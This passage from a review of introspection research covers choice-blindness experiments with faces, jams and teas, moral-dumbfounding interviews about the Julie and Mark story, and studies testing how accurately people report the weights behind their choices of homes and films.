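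People with unlimited time noticed more swaps than people with two or five seconds. But even with unlimited time and less similar faces, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps as they happened. The similarity of the faces had no detectable effect on how often people missed swaps, although independent raters gave one set of pairs an average of 5.7 and the other 3.4 on a scale where 10 meant very similar.

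People who have noticed one swap tend to look out for others. When the researchers excluded all trials after a participant's first detection, the detection rate was even lower.

### Kinds of reasons

Johansson and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for swapped choices by how clearly each referred to one face or the other. The table shows some of the categories and what we can infer about each from the swap.

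| Reason given for the swapped face | What the experimenter can conclude |
|---|---|
| She had dark hair (from someone who had chosen the blonde woman) | This cannot be why the person chose the blonde woman |
| "I simply love this girl" | It is a strong feeling to report about a face the person rejected, but it names no feature |
| She has a nice face | It could apply to either woman |
| I don't know | The person offered no reason |
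| She smiled (said while holding a photograph of a solemn woman) | The person is describing the original face |

The researchers called the remark about dark hair an indisputable confabulation, which seems right. Their claim that the remark about the smile was an unquestionable case of truthful report is too strong. The person remembered something about the face she had chosen, but she might have chosen it for its eyes and remembered the smile as well.

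The reasons people gave for swapped choices differed little from the reasons they gave for real ones. Raters who did not know which reports followed a swap found them just as specific, certain and emotional as the others, though the researchers had expected them to be less so on all three. People laughed about as much in both cases, and were no less likely to be able to give a reason. Their answers averaged 38 characters after a swap and 33 otherwise. The one clear difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, though in only 5% of those reports.

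Differences are hard to detect in answers of 33 characters, so in 2006 Johansson and colleagues collected a new set of reports from 80 people, who had four seconds to make each choice. In one condition, the experimenter asked for reasons and kept quiet. In the other, he encouraged people to talk for up to a minute by nodding, smiling and asking what else they had thought of. The short reports averaged 20 words and the long ones 97. After removing trials where people noticed the swap and some where the recording failed, the researchers had 228 reports of real choices and 163 of swapped ones.

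They compared the two sets by counting kinds of words, such as words expressing doubt or emotion. They also used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that places texts close together if their words tend to occur in similar contexts. This could have picked up differences nobody had thought to look for, but they found very few. One person explaining a real choice described eyes that "look as if they want to explore everything". Another, holding a photo of a face they had rejected, praised its "generous nose".

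Johansson and colleagues suggested in 2005 that, on a radical reading, confabulation might be the norm, and the claim that people report their reasons accurately might be what needs an argument. The results give this view some support. If people usually explain a choice by remembering their reasons, then those asked why they chose a face they had actually rejected should have had less to say or been less sure, but apparently they had no less to say and were no less sure. At the very least, fluency, detail and confidence are poor evidence that a reason is accurate.

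But the reports could also look alike because everyone had much the same task, which was to say something nice about a photograph of a woman. Someone who always chooses the face with the bigger eyes might give "the eyes" as the reason both for a choice they made and for one they didn't, and be right only about the first. The two answers would look the same in a word count.

The researchers could not settle this by looking for confabulation in the ordinary reports, because there people were describing the face they really chose, and any feature they mentioned might have been the reason.

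A swap also gives people false evidence. If someone secretly sets a man's watch back an hour, he will confidently tell you the wrong time, but that doesn't show that he can't tell the time. Similarly, a person who reasonably trusts that the card in her hand is the one she pointed to may give a false reason because the experimenter misled her, even if she usually knows why she chooses things.

### Jam, tea and a warning

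The same laboratory tried the trick in a supermarket in Lund, Sweden. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked 180 shoppers aged 16 to 80 to taste two jams and smell two teas. The researchers had made the jars by gluing two small containers together at the bottom, with a lid at each end and a paper wrapper over the join. Each jar held both jams or both teas, one at each end.

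A shopper tasted the first jam and rated it. While one experimenter talked to her, the other screwed the lid back on and turned the jar upside down. They did the same with the second jar. When the shopper chose a jam and tasted it again to explain her preference, she was tasting the one she had rejected. Each shopper chose between two jams and between two teas, and the experimenters made a swap in only one of those choices.

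Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps immediately. The researchers also counted a swap as detected if the shopper said afterwards that they had noticed it, or remarked only that the sample tasted or smelled stronger, weaker or sweeter the second time. Even by this generous count, shoppers detected only a third of the swaps. When the two samples were very different, as with cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or tea that smelled of mango and tea that smelled of Pernod, they still detected no more than half.

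The study helps check whether the effect depends on something peculiar to faces. It also shows that similarity can matter, since shoppers detected fewer swaps with the most similar pair than with the least similar one, for both jam and tea. The researchers promised half the shoppers a jar or packet of whatever they chose, expecting this to make them more careful. The promise made no difference with jam, and with tea, shoppers who expected a gift detected fewer swaps (20%) than the others (46%). But nobody would care very much about getting the wrong packet of tea, so this result is weak evidence about choices that matter.

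Other researchers have repeated the basic finding many times. Vogel's doctoral thesis from the Lund group, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (2024), lists at least 60 studies, including some that swapped people's answers to surveys about politics and morals. In one of Vogel's own experiments, a 2023 online study, 200 people chose between two faces and then said which facial feature had mattered most. The program showed them the wrong face on eight trials, and they could press a button to say that they had preferred the other one.

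The half of the participants who had not been told about the swaps detected 42% of them. The other half, who were told that swaps would happen and asked to catch them, detected 76%. So surprise and trust explain much of the effect, though apparently not all of it. The uninformed participants also did better than those in the 2005 experiment, who detected 26%. The button may have helped, since pressing it is easier than telling an experimenter that he has handed you the wrong card.

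### Doubts that people keep to themselves

That comparison raises the possibility that some participants notice the swap but are too polite or embarrassed to mention it. If so, they are playing along rather than confabulating when they give a reason for a choice they didn't make.

The 26% figure could be wrong in either direction because of how the 2005 interview was conducted. After asking whether anything seemed odd, the researchers had recorded only one late detection. The others came after they gave people more information. Some of these people may have had doubts all along and waited for permission to say so. Others may have noticed nothing but claimed they had once they heard about the trick, to avoid looking foolish.

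Several observations make widespread pretence unlikely. Of the people who missed every swap in 2005, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a thing on them, which would be an odd thing to say while hiding that it had just happened. In the supermarket, shoppers who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as shoppers who had no swap. Vogel also describes a 2023 eye-tracking study in which people's pupils behaved differently when they reported a swap than when there was none, but differed very little between unreported swaps and ordinary trials. That second difference should have been larger if people had been startled by swaps and kept quiet.

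The possibility that people change their minds is harder to rule out. Some philosophers have suggested that a person who accepts the swapped face now prefers it, without realising that her preference has changed. Her reasons might then accurately explain her present choice. Researchers have found that people's later choices often shift towards the swapped option, which fits this suggestion. But the experimenter asked why she chose the face a few seconds ago, and her answer to that question is still false.

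According to Vogel's review, people generally catch more swaps when their preference is strong, when they feel confident, and when the options differ. The missed swaps therefore come disproportionately from choices where a person hardly cared which option she got. This is a problem because she may have had no definite reason for preferring one of two pleasant strangers, and so nothing accurate to report. The philosopher who compared the stocking study to testing colour vision in the dark could object here on similar grounds. The objection is weaker in this case, because the faces did at least differ, and people who choose again without a swap usually make the same choice as before.

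### An interview that raised detection

The Lund experimenters asked people why they had chosen a face. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues suspected that this question invites justifications and that people could answer it better with expert help. They repeated the card trick in France with 30 management or engineering students, using the same photographs as the 2006 study.

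Each student had three swaps. In two of them, the experimenter handed over the swapped photograph, told the student to look at it carefully, and asked why they had chosen it. In the third, the experimenter handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them turn it over.

The interviewer asked students to return to the moment when the photographs appeared, to hear her question again in their minds and see the faces as they had seen them then. She then went through the choice in smaller and smaller steps. If a student said he had looked first at the face on the right, she asked what he had looked at in it, how he had looked at it, and what came next. She also asked how he had known that he had decided. She never asked why he had chosen the face, and she avoided suggesting anything about what the faces looked like.

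Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after the interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without it. The paper gives slightly different totals elsewhere, which would make the figures 83% and 35%. Students also detected swaps sooner after an interview, noticing 32% as soon as they turned over the photograph, compared with 10% without one.

The interviews also led students to describe what they themselves had done, whereas students who weren't interviewed described the woman, saying for example that she was smiling or seemed friendly. One interviewed student described looking at the whole face and then zooming in on the mouth. Another imagined how the woman would react if he said hello, and a third kept the first face in mind and laid it over the second like a tracing. Reports from the interviews averaged 2,900 words, compared with 208 for reports without an interview.

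The detection rates don't establish Petitmengin and colleagues' conclusion that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can gain access to their decision processes with the right guidance. A student can notice a swap by remembering which face he chose, without knowing why he chose it. Someone who has just spent half an hour recalling a face in detail is likely to notice when he turns over a photograph of someone else, even if everything he said about his reasons was invented.

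The researchers told students to look carefully at the photograph on the trials without an interview, so that the interview would not be the only thing prompting a careful look. This partly equalises attention to the second photograph, but not how much the students had rehearsed the first one. A better control would be an equally long interview about the faces but not the choice.

The interviewer also knew which photographs the experimenter had swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues argued that she could have influenced students only by describing the face, which they could check in the recordings, or by conveying that she wanted them to catch the swap. They thought the second didn't matter, because the interview was meant to help people remember. But a student might well become suspicious if someone questions him for half an hour about one choice out of fifteen while the photograph lies face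 down on the table. In Vogel's online experiment, a warning without any interview brought detection to 76%. The two procedures are too different for a close comparison, but the result suggests that attention and suspicion could account for most of the interview's effect.

We therefore don't know whether the interview gave the students better access to their reasons. Nobody checked whether the student who said he zoomed in on the mouth had done so, though an eye-tracker could have shown it. The experiment does show that people who accept a swapped face often still have a usable memory of the one they chose. Vogel cites similar evidence from another study, in which people recognised faces with 84% accuracy after the card trick. These results weaken the most pessimistic conclusion, that people can't describe their choices because they have no memory of them.

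### Brain activity after an undetected swap

Vogel also had 57 people do the face task in a brain scanner and explain each choice silently to themselves. The scans recorded blood flow, which rises in an area a few seconds after its nerve cells become more active. Vogel compared the scans for explanations given after an undetected swap with those for explanations of real choices.

After an undetected swap, people showed more activity in areas that are also active when people think about what others believe or want. These include the temporoparietal junction, towards the back and side of the brain, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. They also showed more activity in areas of the prefrontal cortex that other studies have linked to checking memories and to mental effort. They took longer to respond as well. No area was more active when people explained a real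 choice than when they explained a swapped one.

Vogel takes this to support the view that people explain themselves the same way they explain others. If people had a special mechanism for knowing their own reasons directly, they would presumably use it when explaining a real choice, and the scans should show this. In Vogel's interpretation, people infer their reasons both for real choices and after a swap, but work harder after a swap because a memory of the original face conflicts with the card they have just seen.

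That is a reasonable reading, and Vogel describes it as tentative. The comparison can reveal only differences between the two conditions. If people try to consult their own reasons whenever someone asks for them, but fail after a swap, a special mechanism for doing so might be equally active in both conditions, and the comparison would miss it. The areas also have several functions, so activity in them doesn't prove that people were treating themselves as they would treat a stranger. Since the explanations were silent, nobody knows what people were saying to themselves.

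In the scans, all the extra activity after a swap was on the right side of the brain, which Vogel sees as a challenge to Gazzaniga's idea that an interpreter in the left hemisphere makes up the stories. But people probably used the left hemisphere for language in both conditions, and that activity would cancel out when the conditions are compared. Still, this kind of experiment doesn't support the left-hemisphere idea.

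Vogel points out that confabulation and false information always occur together after a swap, so the scans cannot separate the effort of making up a reason from the effort of coping with the wrong face. Vogel suggests a test that involves no trick. People would choose between charities that differ in several ways, including some they would be embarrassed to care about, such as how much a donation improves the donor's status. Much as Morris and colleagues did, researchers would then compare the weights people say they gave each factor with the weights fitted to their choices. This would show whether people understate the embarrassing factors, especially when someone else is listening.

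## Moral judgments that outlast their reasons

Some people asked to defend a moral judgment run out of reasons but keep the judgment. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy named this moral dumbfounding and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

### The interviews

In 2000, researchers reported interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe the five tasks the students were given. One was a story about a man who must steal a drug to save his wife's life (the "Heinz dilemma"), which the researchers expected students to reason about calmly. They expected the other four to provoke a strong reaction that students could not justify. Two were stories, one about incest and one about cannibalism. The other two were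 requests to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it and to sign away one's soul after death.

In the incest story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception and enjoy it. They decide to keep it secret and not do it again, and they feel closer afterwards. The interviewer asked whether this was OK, then argued against whatever reason a student gave for saying no. If a student mentioned birth defects, he pointed to the contraception. If she said the two would suffer emotionally, he reminded her that they hadn't. He also argued that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting.

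At first 20% of students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did (results quoted in Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015, *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*). The remaining 68% includes everyone who still disapproved, even students who thought they had a good reason, so it is not the rate of dumbfounding, though it is sometimes taken as that. The researchers who ran the study also looked for more direct signs, such as dropped arguments, frowns of self-doubt, bare declarations ("It's just wrong to do that!") and admissions that the student couldn't explain. Haidt told The Believer that some students seemed flustered, while others were what Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said they couldn't explain it.

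Most researchers cite *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) as an unpublished manuscript. Lund University did issue it as a 29-page departmental report, but it never went through peer review at a journal. According to *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), it was the only evidence for dumbfounding for almost two decades, while psychologists and philosophers widely discussed the phenomenon. That doesn't make the finding false, but a theory of moral judgment needs more support than 30 students at one university can give it. The report also leaves out the exact wording of the interviewer's rebuttals, which matters because critics later argued that students had misunderstood what he wanted from them.

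### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt made dumbfounding famous by using it to support the general theory he set out in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001). He argued against psychologists who thought that people normally reach moral judgments by reasoning. A story from later dumbfounding research, in which a family cook and eat their dog after a car kills it, can illustrate the four main links in his model.

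Suppose a woman hears about this at dinner. She immediately feels that it was wrong, without being aware of weighing anything. This is the first link, from intuition to judgment. When her husband asks why it was wrong, she looks for arguments and comes up with disease and the effect on the children. This is the second link, from judgment to reasons found afterwards.

The third link runs from her reasons to other people. Haidt thought that reasons persuade mainly by giving the listener a new intuition, so she might do better by asking her husband to imagine their own dog on the plate than by proving anything about disease. In the fourth link, her friends may start to disapprove simply because she does, even if she gives no reasons.

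Haidt added two links that he thought people use less often. A person may reason her way to a judgment that contradicts her first intuition, or may reflect privately until she has a different intuition, for example by imagining herself in someone else's position.

Haidt thought moral reasoning had some use, but that people do it mostly after judging and mostly for an audience. This is close to the argumentative theory's account of reasoning in general. If he is right, the woman's remark about disease is a poor guide to why she disapproved, though it may be a good argument.

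Dumbfounding seems to support the first two links. If she had based her judgment on fear of disease, she should have changed her mind when she learned that the meat was safe. But this evidence doesn't show that an emotion produced the judgment or that she had no reason for it. McHugh, McGann and colleagues point out in *Reasons or rationalizations* that Haidt did not clearly separate reasoning from having reasons. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road has a reason for braking, even though he doesn't deliberate.

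### Students who did not believe the story

Royzman and colleagues suspected that the interviewer had not refuted the students' reasons. A student who says that sex will damage the siblings' relationship may not believe it when told that sex made them closer.

The researchers first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students found it easy to believe that Julie and Mark would keep the secret (83 on average), but much harder to believe that the relationship would not suffer (25) or that nothing bad would come of it for the pair or those close to them (20).

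Next they interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. These students could choose reasons from a list and add their own. The interviewer then went through the precautions in the story and said it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 disapproving students who heard this changed their verdict, but 17 dropped at least one reason. Fifteen of the 21, including two who did so before the rebuttal, chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. This looks very similar to the original result.

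The researchers then asked the students whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, and all 21 said no. When the interviewer asked 17 of them why they had withdrawn reasons they evidently still believed, all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have. Some couldn't explain why they had done so. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm was possible.

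Students even withdrew reasons that the rebuttal did not refute. Twelve had said the act was wrong because it could have harmed the siblings. The lack of harm does not refute that reason, just as getting home safely does not mean a drunk driver wasn't reckless. Ten had appealed to a moral rule, such as that incest is inherently wrong, and seven of them later said they had no strong reason. So when people in this sort of interview say they have no reason, that is weak evidence that they don't have one.

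However, the interviews can't show that the students' belief in harm came before their judgment. Kurt Gray and colleagues found in 2014 that people tend to see harm in acts they consider wrong, even when the acts seem to have no victim. Royzman and colleagues accept that some of their students may have expected harm because they already disapproved. Such a student would not be dumbfounded, because she sincerely believes something that supports her verdict. But she would have made the judgment first and formed the belief afterward, as Haidt described.

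In a final study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count only people who had no reason to support their verdict. They surveyed 53 students over several weeks. Fourteen accepted that the siblings' act did no harm and held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Four of these 14 had said the act was not OK, so the researchers interviewed them and pointed out the conflict. One gave up her verdict, another gave up her principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what most people think. The fourth kept both his verdict and his principle, which gave a rate of 1 in 53, or about 2%.

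That figure makes dumbfounding look rarer than the study warrants. Most of the 53 could not have counted as dumbfounded, because they had a supporting reason or didn't disapprove. Only three people disapproved without a supporting reason, and one of them still did so after questioning. The other two had held a verdict that contradicted their stated beliefs until somebody pointed it out. McHugh and colleagues add that this interview also put people under social pressure, this time to be consistent.

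### Stricter measures

*Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) was the first peer-reviewed attempt to repeat the original interviews. Across four stories, participants admitted having no reason 17% of the time and made unsupported declarations 9% of the time. The researchers then ran the task on a computer, without an interviewer. After reading rebuttals, participants chose between saying that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, and that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. The second answer counted as dumbfounding and made up 20% of responses in a college sample and 16% in an online one. Counting bare declarations in the written answers as well raises those figures to 32% and 24%.

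In *Reasons or rationalizations*, the same team argued against Royzman and colleagues that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that one's judgment is based on it. Similarly, someone with two reasons to vacuum early may act on only one of them.

They gave the incest story to 110 people, and 20 chose the dumbfounded answer. When they excluded everyone who agreed with a harm-based or rule-based reason, as Royzman and colleagues had done, only 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. They then excluded only people who had both agreed with a reason and written it down themselves before seeing any rebuttals. This left 52 people, of whom 8 (15%) were dumbfounded.

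The stricter rule has some support. Of the 22 people who said there was nothing wrong with the act, 12 had agreed with one of the reasons for condemning it, so agreement alone doesn't settle what someone will conclude. A few of the 12 may have been consistent, since a person can expect an affair to end badly without thinking it wrong. But the stricter rule can miss reasons, because people don't write down everything that moves them, especially if they think it obvious. Some of the 8 may have had a reason they didn't mention.

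In *Just wrong?*, McHugh and other colleagues used the computer task outside the West. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the dumbfounded answer for each story.

| Story | Chinese sample (42 people) | Indian sample (181) | Mainly Middle Eastern and North African sample (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a drug to save a wife | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Pushing one person off a bridge to save five | 21% | 26% | 19% |
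| Sibling incest | 17% | 18% | not used |
| Eating part of a corpse | 31% | 24% | not used |
| Breaking a promise to a dying mother | not used | not used | 9% |
| Eating the family dog | not used | not used | 16% |

About half of the Chinese and Indian participants gave the answer at least once across four stories, so it is not limited to Western students or to stories about incest.

The bridge story makes it less clear what the response means, though. Someone who thinks it wrong to push a man to his death has an obvious reason, which is that the push kills him. When she says she can't think of a reason, she may mean she can't think of one that answers the argument about saving five others. Some people who chose the same answer about incest may have meant something similar.

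### What a rebuttal can test

Suppose an interviewer tells Anna about a man who promised his dying mother he would visit her grave every week, and then didn't. Anna says this was wrong because it would hurt his mother. The interviewer points out that his mother is dead. Anna accepts this and says his sister must have been upset. The interviewer replies that nobody else knew about the promise. Anna thinks for a while and says, "I don't know. It's just wrong."

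Haidt would say that Anna disapproved as soon as she heard the story and then looked for victims. But she may also believe that people should keep their promises whether or not anyone gets hurt. She might not have said so because it seemed too obvious, or because the interviewer kept talking about harm. "It's just wrong" would then be a short way of stating her principle.

If Anna really accepts both rebuttals, her verdict doesn't now depend on the feelings of the mother or the sister. To find out what it does depend on, the interviewer could change the story so that the man had only privately intended to visit the grave. If Anna no longer objects, the promise mattered, even though she never mentioned it. The interviewer still wouldn't know whether she had applied a principle about promises or the promise had triggered an intuition.

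The rebuttals also don't prove that her first reason played no part in forming her verdict. Royzman and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which people read cases suggesting that risk-taking makes someone either a better or a worse firefighter. When the experimenters then told them that the evidence was worthless, the opinions it had produced hardly changed. A moral judgment might outlast its original reason in the same way.

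People may also have reasons that the interviewer's question doesn't bring out. Uhlmann and Zhu studied reactions to offensive but harmless acts, and found that participants were dumbfounded less often when justifying a judgment of the person than when justifying a judgment of the act. A student who can't say what was wrong with eating the dog may be able to say a lot about what sort of person would do it. People could also lack practice in giving reasons. According to *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, they learn that taboo acts are wrong mostly by seeing others react with disgust and change the subject, so they seldom hear the reasons discussed.

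The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch suggest that students may have had a larger concern that they had trouble expressing. In Madagascar, where the two did their fieldwork, people say that incest brings calamity on whole communities but can't satisfactorily explain why. Astuti and Bloch think these people are contemplating what would become of kinship and society if incest were allowed. They propose that the American students had a similar worry, which facts about Julie and Mark's contraception could not relieve. They did not test this on students, but an interviewer could start by asking what it would be like to live in a society where brothers and sisters were free to do as Julie and Mark did.

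## Cases in which people report their thinking accurately

Morris and colleagues studied choices between homes and between films. People usually make these choices by weighing several things they care about, so the researchers could check what their reasons were. This wasn't possible with the students who condemned Julie and Mark, who may have had reasons they couldn't state.

### One hundred choices

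For each choice, participants saw a table that described two homes or films on nine attributes, and had to wait seven seconds before choosing. They did ten practice rounds before the 100 choices that counted. In the first study everyone saw the same pairs of homes, and in the second a computer generated new pairs for each person. In the third, participants chose between real films, described by attributes such as the quality of their plot, dialogue and cinematography. They then had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, which gave them some reason to choose carefully.

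The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say that anyone would ask about it. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to their choices, from not at all to completely determining them, and said in which direction it had counted.

They then answered questions about three shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, treating every attribute that matters as equally important, and noting which home is better on an attribute but not by how much. Suppose one home has 2,000 square feet and the other 1,600, and homes in the study range from 1,000 to 3,000. Someone who considers the size of the difference might score the homes 0.5 and 0.3 for size. Someone using the third shortcut scores them 1 and 0, and would give the same scores if one home were three times the size of the other.

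A person can use no short cut, any one of the three, or the third combined with either of the others, so there are six possible methods. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and estimated how probable each one was. Their procedure penalised flexible methods, because otherwise the full weighted sum could come out as the most probable just by reproducing the simpler methods' predictions.

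### A worked example

To score a person's report, the researchers calculated the correlation between the weights she reported and the weights that best fitted her choices. Here are some invented weights for a renter who considers only four attributes.

| Attribute | Weight fitted to her choices | Weight she reports |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Quiet street | 0.2 | 0.4 |
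| Garden | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Both columns average 0.4. For each attribute, take the amount by which each weight differs from 0.4 and multiply the two differences together. Size gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, the kitchen gives 0.1 × −0.1 = −0.01, the street gives −0.2 × 0 = 0, and the garden gives −0.3 × −0.4 = 0.12. These add up to 0.31. The squared differences add up to 0.30 in the first column and 0.42 in the second. The correlation is therefore

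r = 0.31 / √(0.30 × 0.42) ≈ 0.87

This correlation is about as high as the best average in the study, yet the renter has made a mistake that would matter to a letting agent. She says a quiet street matters more to her than the kitchen, but the kitchen counted more than twice as much in her choices. The correlation stays high because she is right about size and the garden, which lie furthest from the average.

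A correlation also doesn't reflect differences in scale. If she had halved every weight she reported, she would have said that size mattered about half as much as it did, but the correlation would still be 0.87. Morris and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights, which is 0.15 in this example and would rise to 0.20 if she halved her answers.

### How accurate people were

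The table gives the results for the people whose answers the researchers analysed. Weights could range from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average correlation without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for each person's three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
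| Average gap between reported and fitted weights | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| People who named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. A man who chooses every home by its size, and says so, gets a correlation of 1. His report is accurate, but he had very little to remember. The second row of correlations shows that such people don't account for the whole result. They also don't explain why people were less accurate about films, because the difference remains when they are excluded.

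People might also have scored well merely by knowing which attributes they had ignored. A renter who never looked at the garden, for example, could easily report giving it a weight of zero. The researchers checked this by leaving out attributes that people reported giving almost no weight, and the correlations hardly changed. The results for the three most heavily weighted attributes are lower, especially for films, but people evidently knew something about how they had traded off the attributes they did use.

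The figures for naming the whole method are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. The researchers compared them with a chance rate of 1 in 6, the accuracy expected from picking one of the six methods at random. But 40% of participants used the full weighted sum, so someone with no self-knowledge who always denied using short cuts would have been right about as often as the participants were. The better evidence is that participants who used a particular short cut were about twice as likely to report it as those who did not. That difference could not arise if everyone gave the same standard answer.

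### Paid observers

In two further studies, Morris and colleagues paired each of 421 observers with someone who had already chosen homes or films. Each observer saw the same 100 pairs, waited seven seconds each time, learned which option the person had chosen and clicked it. The observers then answered the same questions about how that person had chosen. Unlike the original participants, they earned a bonus for accuracy.

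The people who made the choices still gave more accurate reports than the observers. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the observers averaged about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the whole method correctly, though the evidence for this difference was weaker.

Observers got a good deal right, so a person could produce a fairly accurate report of this kind without introspection. But these observers, unlike those in the job applicant study, were less accurate than the people they described, even though they had seen every choice.

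The choosers may instead have based their reports on past experience. If Daniel has hated noise since he rented a flat above a bar, he can report that traffic mattered a lot to him without having observed how he made any of the 100 choices.

Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, though they should have had more to draw on. Observers with a demographic background similar to the chooser's were also no better at describing the chooser's decisions. Neither finding is strong evidence against the story about Daniel, because one bad flat is enough to teach him that he hates noise, and many people of his age and background sleep through it. The researchers accept that their data do not rule out such explanations.

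They suggest a stronger test, in which researchers alter how people choose in a way nobody would predict, for example with a subtle visual cue, and see whether people can report the change. People who passed could not be relying on what they already knew about themselves. The experiments with stockings and word pairs give some reason to expect people would fail.

### What experts expected

The researchers also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights, but the actual correlations were 0.80 and 0.86. Only three experts predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, predicting 0.32 on average.

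The experts' average prediction for naming the whole method was 36%, which was almost exactly right, so they were not pessimistic about everything. But they greatly underestimated how well participants would know what mattered to them, even though the experts knew that participants had been told to pay attention.

### Limits of the home and film studies

Participants chose flats from a table that listed nine attributes to consider, and the questions afterwards listed the same nine. Few people choose a flat this way. A renter might be swayed by the smell of the hallway or the friendliness of the agent, and might not think of either when explaining her choice. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of attributes that nobody spells out for them.

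The task also could not reveal some of the errors that interested Nisbett and Wilson. The researchers shuffled the order of the two homes, dropped anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, and did not ask about position. If a participant slightly favoured the home on the right without knowing it, that would not have counted against the accuracy of his report.

Before answering the detailed questions, participants described in their own words how they had chosen. The published results leave out these descriptions, which would be the closest thing in the study to an ordinary answer to "why?". The study therefore shows that people can fill in a list of weights fairly accurately, but not how good their explanations in their own words were.

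Some other features of the studies may have made these choices easier to report than everyday ones. Participants made the same sort of choice repeatedly, with little at stake, which could have pushed them towards simple methods that are easy to describe. But repetition could also have made choosing habitual and so harder to report. The researchers excluded about a fifth of the people they recruited for the three studies, for reasons such as failing questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. People may also be less accurate or less candid about how they choose between other people, when they might not want to know about or admit to a prejudice.

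The fitted weights are estimates too, from models that assume a person used the same weights and method throughout and that the attributes did not interact. A renter who wants a garden only if the street is quiet violates the second assumption. Morris and colleagues argue that such errors add noise, so people are probably more accurate than the figures suggest. That is plausible for attributes on the list, but unmeasured influences could make people look better informed than they are.

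Accuracy also varied widely between people, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Differences in choice method, in how well the models fitted and in how well people understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation. None of the other measures, which included attention, reasoning ability and how insightful people considered themselves to be, reliably predicted accuracy. Some of the variation is probably noise, since each person's correlation is based on only nine pairs of numbers.

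One later study found much poorer self-knowledge. For *What You Bring to the Table* (2026), an undergraduate thesis, Farber asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and to rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. Food may be different, because people eat out of habit and have opinions about what they ought to eat. But the mismatch may only reflect poor estimates of what people cared about. Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed about 100 choices to measure one person's weights well, and more than half of Farber's participants showed no systematic strategy. This result from a student thesis is a reason to test food choice properly, but not to discount the home studies.

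### Why some thoughts are reportable

The home studies show that people can be accurate, but not why. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) had earlier tried to use a theory of memory to predict which reports would be accurate. They assumed that people can directly report only what they are attending to, or were attending to a moment ago. They called this the content of short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items at once. Some of it passes into long-term memory, where people may or may not be able to find it later.

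Their example is mental arithmetic. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 may first work out 7 × 45, carrying a 3 to get 315, then remember that number while she works out 10 × 45, and add the two to get 765. Each intermediate number passes through short-term memory, so she can say it aloud as she goes or repeat it just afterwards. The same person can't describe how she added 3 and 4, because she recalled the answer in one step, with nothing in between to attend to.

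With practice, people can lose the ability to report how they do a task. A learner driver can describe every stage of changing gear, but after a few years she does it without attending to the stages and can no longer report them. Ericsson and Simon compared this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run faster but stops it from displaying its intermediate steps. On their theory, a person may be able to report a process this year but not next year, so it makes little sense to ask whether people have access to their mental processes in general.

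Ericsson and Simon pointed out that much of the "content" that Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can know is what Ericsson and Simon expected to find in short-term memory. In their view, people gave false answers in the 1977 studies because the experimenters asked for information that had never been in short-term memory. In the shock experiment, for example, the interviewer asked a participant why he had taken more shock than average. He had not been thinking about the average, so he could only speculate.

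Ericsson and Simon also noted that in Maier's experiment with the two cords, everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step mentioned the hint, while those who said the solution came all at once did not. They thought the second group had recognised the answer so quickly that they kept no lasting memory of the hint. That may be right, but a person who remembers the hint will naturally describe it as a step, so the pattern could appear even if both groups solved the problem the same way.

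A weakness of the theory is that it can be used to explain away almost any false report after the fact, because one can always say the person never attended to what she got wrong. Ericsson and Simon admitted that the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed contained little evidence about what participants had attended to, so they could only speculate. To test the theory, researchers have to decide in advance what participants must be attending to and then check whether participants report it.

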